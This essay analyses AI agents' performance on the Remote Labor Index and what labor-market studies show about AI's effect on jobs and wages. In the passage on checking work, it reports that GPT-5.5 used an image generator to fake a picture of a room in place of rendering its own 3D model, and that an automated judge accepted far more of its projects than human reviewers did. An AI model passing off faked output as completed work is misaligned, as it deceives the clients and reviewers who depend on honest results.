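AI-Work assumes that the agents can do the jobs. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* tests that ability on 240 projects from professional freelancers, including 3D models, floor plans, animated advertisements and data analysis. The average project took a person 29 hours and cost $633, although half cost $200 or less. Three reviewers compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version.

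When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Import AI (2026) gives the highest score as 16.1% and dates it to July 2026. The leaderboard has no scores for newer models such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which might do considerably better.

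Part of the improvement came from giving agents more resources. The first agents could spend up to $30 per project. The limit later rose to $50, or $150 for Fable 5. A second agent now also criticizes the work until that agent approves the work or the budget runs out.

Human pay averaged about $22 an hour. As a rough comparison, if Fable 5 spent its full $150 on a project of average length and succeeded, it would cost about $5 for each hour of human work. But at a success rate of 15.8%, a client would spend $949 on attempts for every acceptable project, which is more than the professional's average price. The agent would break even at about $100 per attempt if checking its work cost nothing. A client who could predict which projects the agent would do well would save much more. The cost of compute may therefore already cap pay at a low level for about a sixth of these projects, but it can't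 for the rest, because no agent can do them acceptably.

Clients also can't yet rely on AI to check the work. An automated judge that the Center for AI Safety built accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, almost three times as many as human reviewers did. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a room instead of rendering its own crude 3D model. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice this.

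Agents were no less successful on projects that took people longer, so METR's time horizons, which come largely from software tasks, are a poor guide to which freelance work agents will take over first. The index leaves out physical work and projects that involve talking to the client. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect AI systems with higher scores to be more useful, but note that the tasks are too self-contained for even a very high score to mean that AI can do a whole job.

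### Missing white-collar jobs

Agents that fail most projects could still reduce demand for people, since a firm may need fewer employees if AI does some of their tasks. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* reviews research that found freelance postings for writing and coding fell by 21% relative to postings for more manual work after generative AI arrived. Postings for image creation fell by 17%.

The wider job market has also weakened for office workers. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, a group that former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo co-founded. The United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than if growth had continued at its 2005–2019 pace. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The report attributes the gap to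 employers hiring fewer people rather than to layoffs. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% below its recent average.

Comparing employment with an old trend can show that something changed, but not why. The shortfall is 4.5% of the expected number of jobs, and job growth about 0.7 percentage points a year below trend since 2019 would be enough to produce it. The researchers mention higher interest rates and the reversal of heavy pandemic hiring as possible causes.

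Companies themselves have linked a much smaller number of jobs to AI. According to the Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live*, they attributed more than 100,000 job cuts to AI in the first half of 2026. Some may have blamed AI for cuts they would have made anyway, and the count leaves out people companies decided not to hire.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records to compare similar workers in different occupations. It follows between 3.5 and 5 million employees at firms that use the payroll company ADP, and divides occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could affect.

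Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations is 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). A year earlier, the gap was 15%. The gap comes from reduced hiring, as young employees did not leave or get dismissed at a higher rate. The decline is concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them do the tasks.

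Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by 4%, compared with 6% for the whole sample. Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that AI has not caused widespread job losses and cite three studies from 2025 that also found no broad decline in exposed occupations.

They also test other explanations for the decline among the young by comparing occupations that are similar in other respects.

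| Difference between occupations that the comparison removes | Shortfall in young employment, most versus least exposed fifth |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 points |
| Remote work | 15.2 points |
| Share of college graduates | 9.1 points |
| All three | 8.0 points |

Adjusting for interest rates by this measure barely changes the shortfall, and leaving out technology firms, which hired heavily during the pandemic, also makes little difference. Adjusting for education matters much more, and with all three adjustments the shortfall is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. This is hard to interpret. Graduates may have had other problems, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. But AI is particularly good at what people learn from textbooks, so adjusting for education may also remove part of the effect of AI.

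The timing is also ambiguous. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose by 13 points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020, then fell by 30. The first 13 points of that fall only reversed the pandemic boom. The other 17 came after November 2022, and the decline continued long after interest rates had peaked. Brynjolfsson and colleagues discuss one study that found exposed jobs were deteriorating before ChatGPT and another that attributes much of the pattern to remote work.

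Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers grew by 13.2 points in the ADP sample but by only 2.2 points in the national American Community Survey, with an interval that includes zero. The ADP firms are larger than average, so they may not represent the whole economy. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) also reports that estimates that account for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to the method. The data are good evidence that young people in exposed occupations are doing worse at these firms, but weaker evidence of how much of this is due to AI.

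### Lower pay or fewer jobs

If agents capped the pay for a task, wages might fall in exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find little sign of this in base salaries. Starting pay for young recruits shows no clear relationship with exposure, although the data exclude bonuses and shares, which are important in many exposed occupations.

*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (2026), by Edlich and Slok of the investment firm Apollo, reports the opposite pattern. It compares 321 occupations before and after 2023 and finds that real wage growth declined by 6.7% in occupations that use AI heavily, with no detectable effect on employment. The decline was 24.3% for service workers, and top earners had no significant decline.

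The two employment results may be compatible. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, so an average over all ages could easily hide their losses. The wage results are harder to reconcile. Edlich and Slok's design controls for permanent differences between occupations and for changes that affect all of them equally, but anything else that slowed pay in the same occupations after 2023 would look like an effect of AI. The effect is also largest among low-paid service workers, which is surprising if AI is best at office work.

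According to *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, graduates whose majors are most exposed to AI had initial employment 5 percentage points lower and earnings 13% lower. Earnings were lower partly because graduates moved to lower-paying sectors. So salaries within an occupation can hold steady while the people who would have entered it earn less elsewhere.

Several theories could explain stable salaries and reduced hiring. Employers rarely cut pay quickly, so a firm that could use an agent for less than the salary it usually pays might stop recruiting instead. A fall in demand for the firm's services could have the same effect. AI may also take over the supporting tasks in some jobs, which can raise pay, and the expert tasks in others, which can lower it. If both happen at once, average pay could stay roughly the same.

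### Telling a wage ceiling from a fall in demand

A ceiling on wages and an ordinary fall in demand may look the same in wage and employment data, even if pay adjusts immediately. Suppose 100 bookkeepers earn $25 an hour. Every $1 rise in the wage attracts four more bookkeepers and reduces the number that clients want by four. The next table compares what happens if clients want 40 fewer bookkeepers at every wage with what happens if agents arrive that do the same work for $20 an hour.

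| Situation | Wage | Human bookkeepers | Copies, in full-time equivalents | Total work done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $25 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Demand falls by 40 | $20 | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Agents arrive at $20 | $20 | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| Demand falls by 40, then recovers | $25 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Agents arrive, then demand rises by 40 | $20 | 80 | 80 | 160 |
| Agents arrive, then their cost rises to $22 | $22 | 88 | 24 | 112 |

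The second and third rows have the same pay and human employment but different total amounts of bookkeeping. The total falls when demand falls and rises when agents make the service cheaper. A statistician who counted only employees would miss this difference.

Later changes in demand or labor supply can also help test whether the cost of an agent sets a ceiling on the wage. Higher demand ordinarily raises the wage and draws people back, but under a ceiling copies do all the additional work. If lower interest rates or the end of a hiring slump restored young people's jobs and pay, that would be evidence against a ceiling. If many bookkeepers retired, the bookkeeping wage would normally rise, but with enough spare compute it would stay at the cost of an agent.

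A sudden change in the cost of agents would be an especially useful test, because it may be unrelated to demand for the service. The release of a strong model's weights might lower the cost within weeks, and a restriction on selling AI services in one country might raise it there. If the cost of agents sets a ceiling on pay, pay for the affected tasks should move in the same direction as that cost, and pay for other tasks in the same industry should follow it less closely. Researchers would need to measure the full cost of an accepted piece of work, including failures and checks. Comparing wages with chip rents alone could be misleading, because chip rents rose in 2026 while token prices fell.

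Freelance markets would be the best place to look, because bids can change from one job to the next while salaries adjust slowly. A platform would have most of the necessary data if it recorded each job's price, whether a person or an agent did the work, and whether the client accepted the result.

The broader theories about wages also differ in what they predict beyond a single task.

| Theory | What should happen as copies multiply | What would count against it |
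|---|---|---|
| Scarce land or energy drives wages down | Owners of land and energy receive a growing share of income | Wages fall while that share stays near its present level |
| Copies outrun other capital | Wages fall while returns on buildings and equipment rise, then recover as investment catches up | Wages stay low after equipment has caught up |
| Some essential tasks still need people | Pay for those tasks rises | That pay stagnates while agents greatly expand the other tasks |
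| Customers value human service | Many customers still pay extra for a person after AI matches the quality | Most customers switch to AI |

Few of these tests are possible yet, because agents do only a small part of most kinds of work and their use is very uneven. In the data that Brynjolfsson and colleagues use, an occupation in the most automated group accounts for 0.73% of conversations with Claude on average, compared with 0.05% for one in the least automated group. Most of the theories would predict little change in average wages at this stage, including those that predict a large change later.
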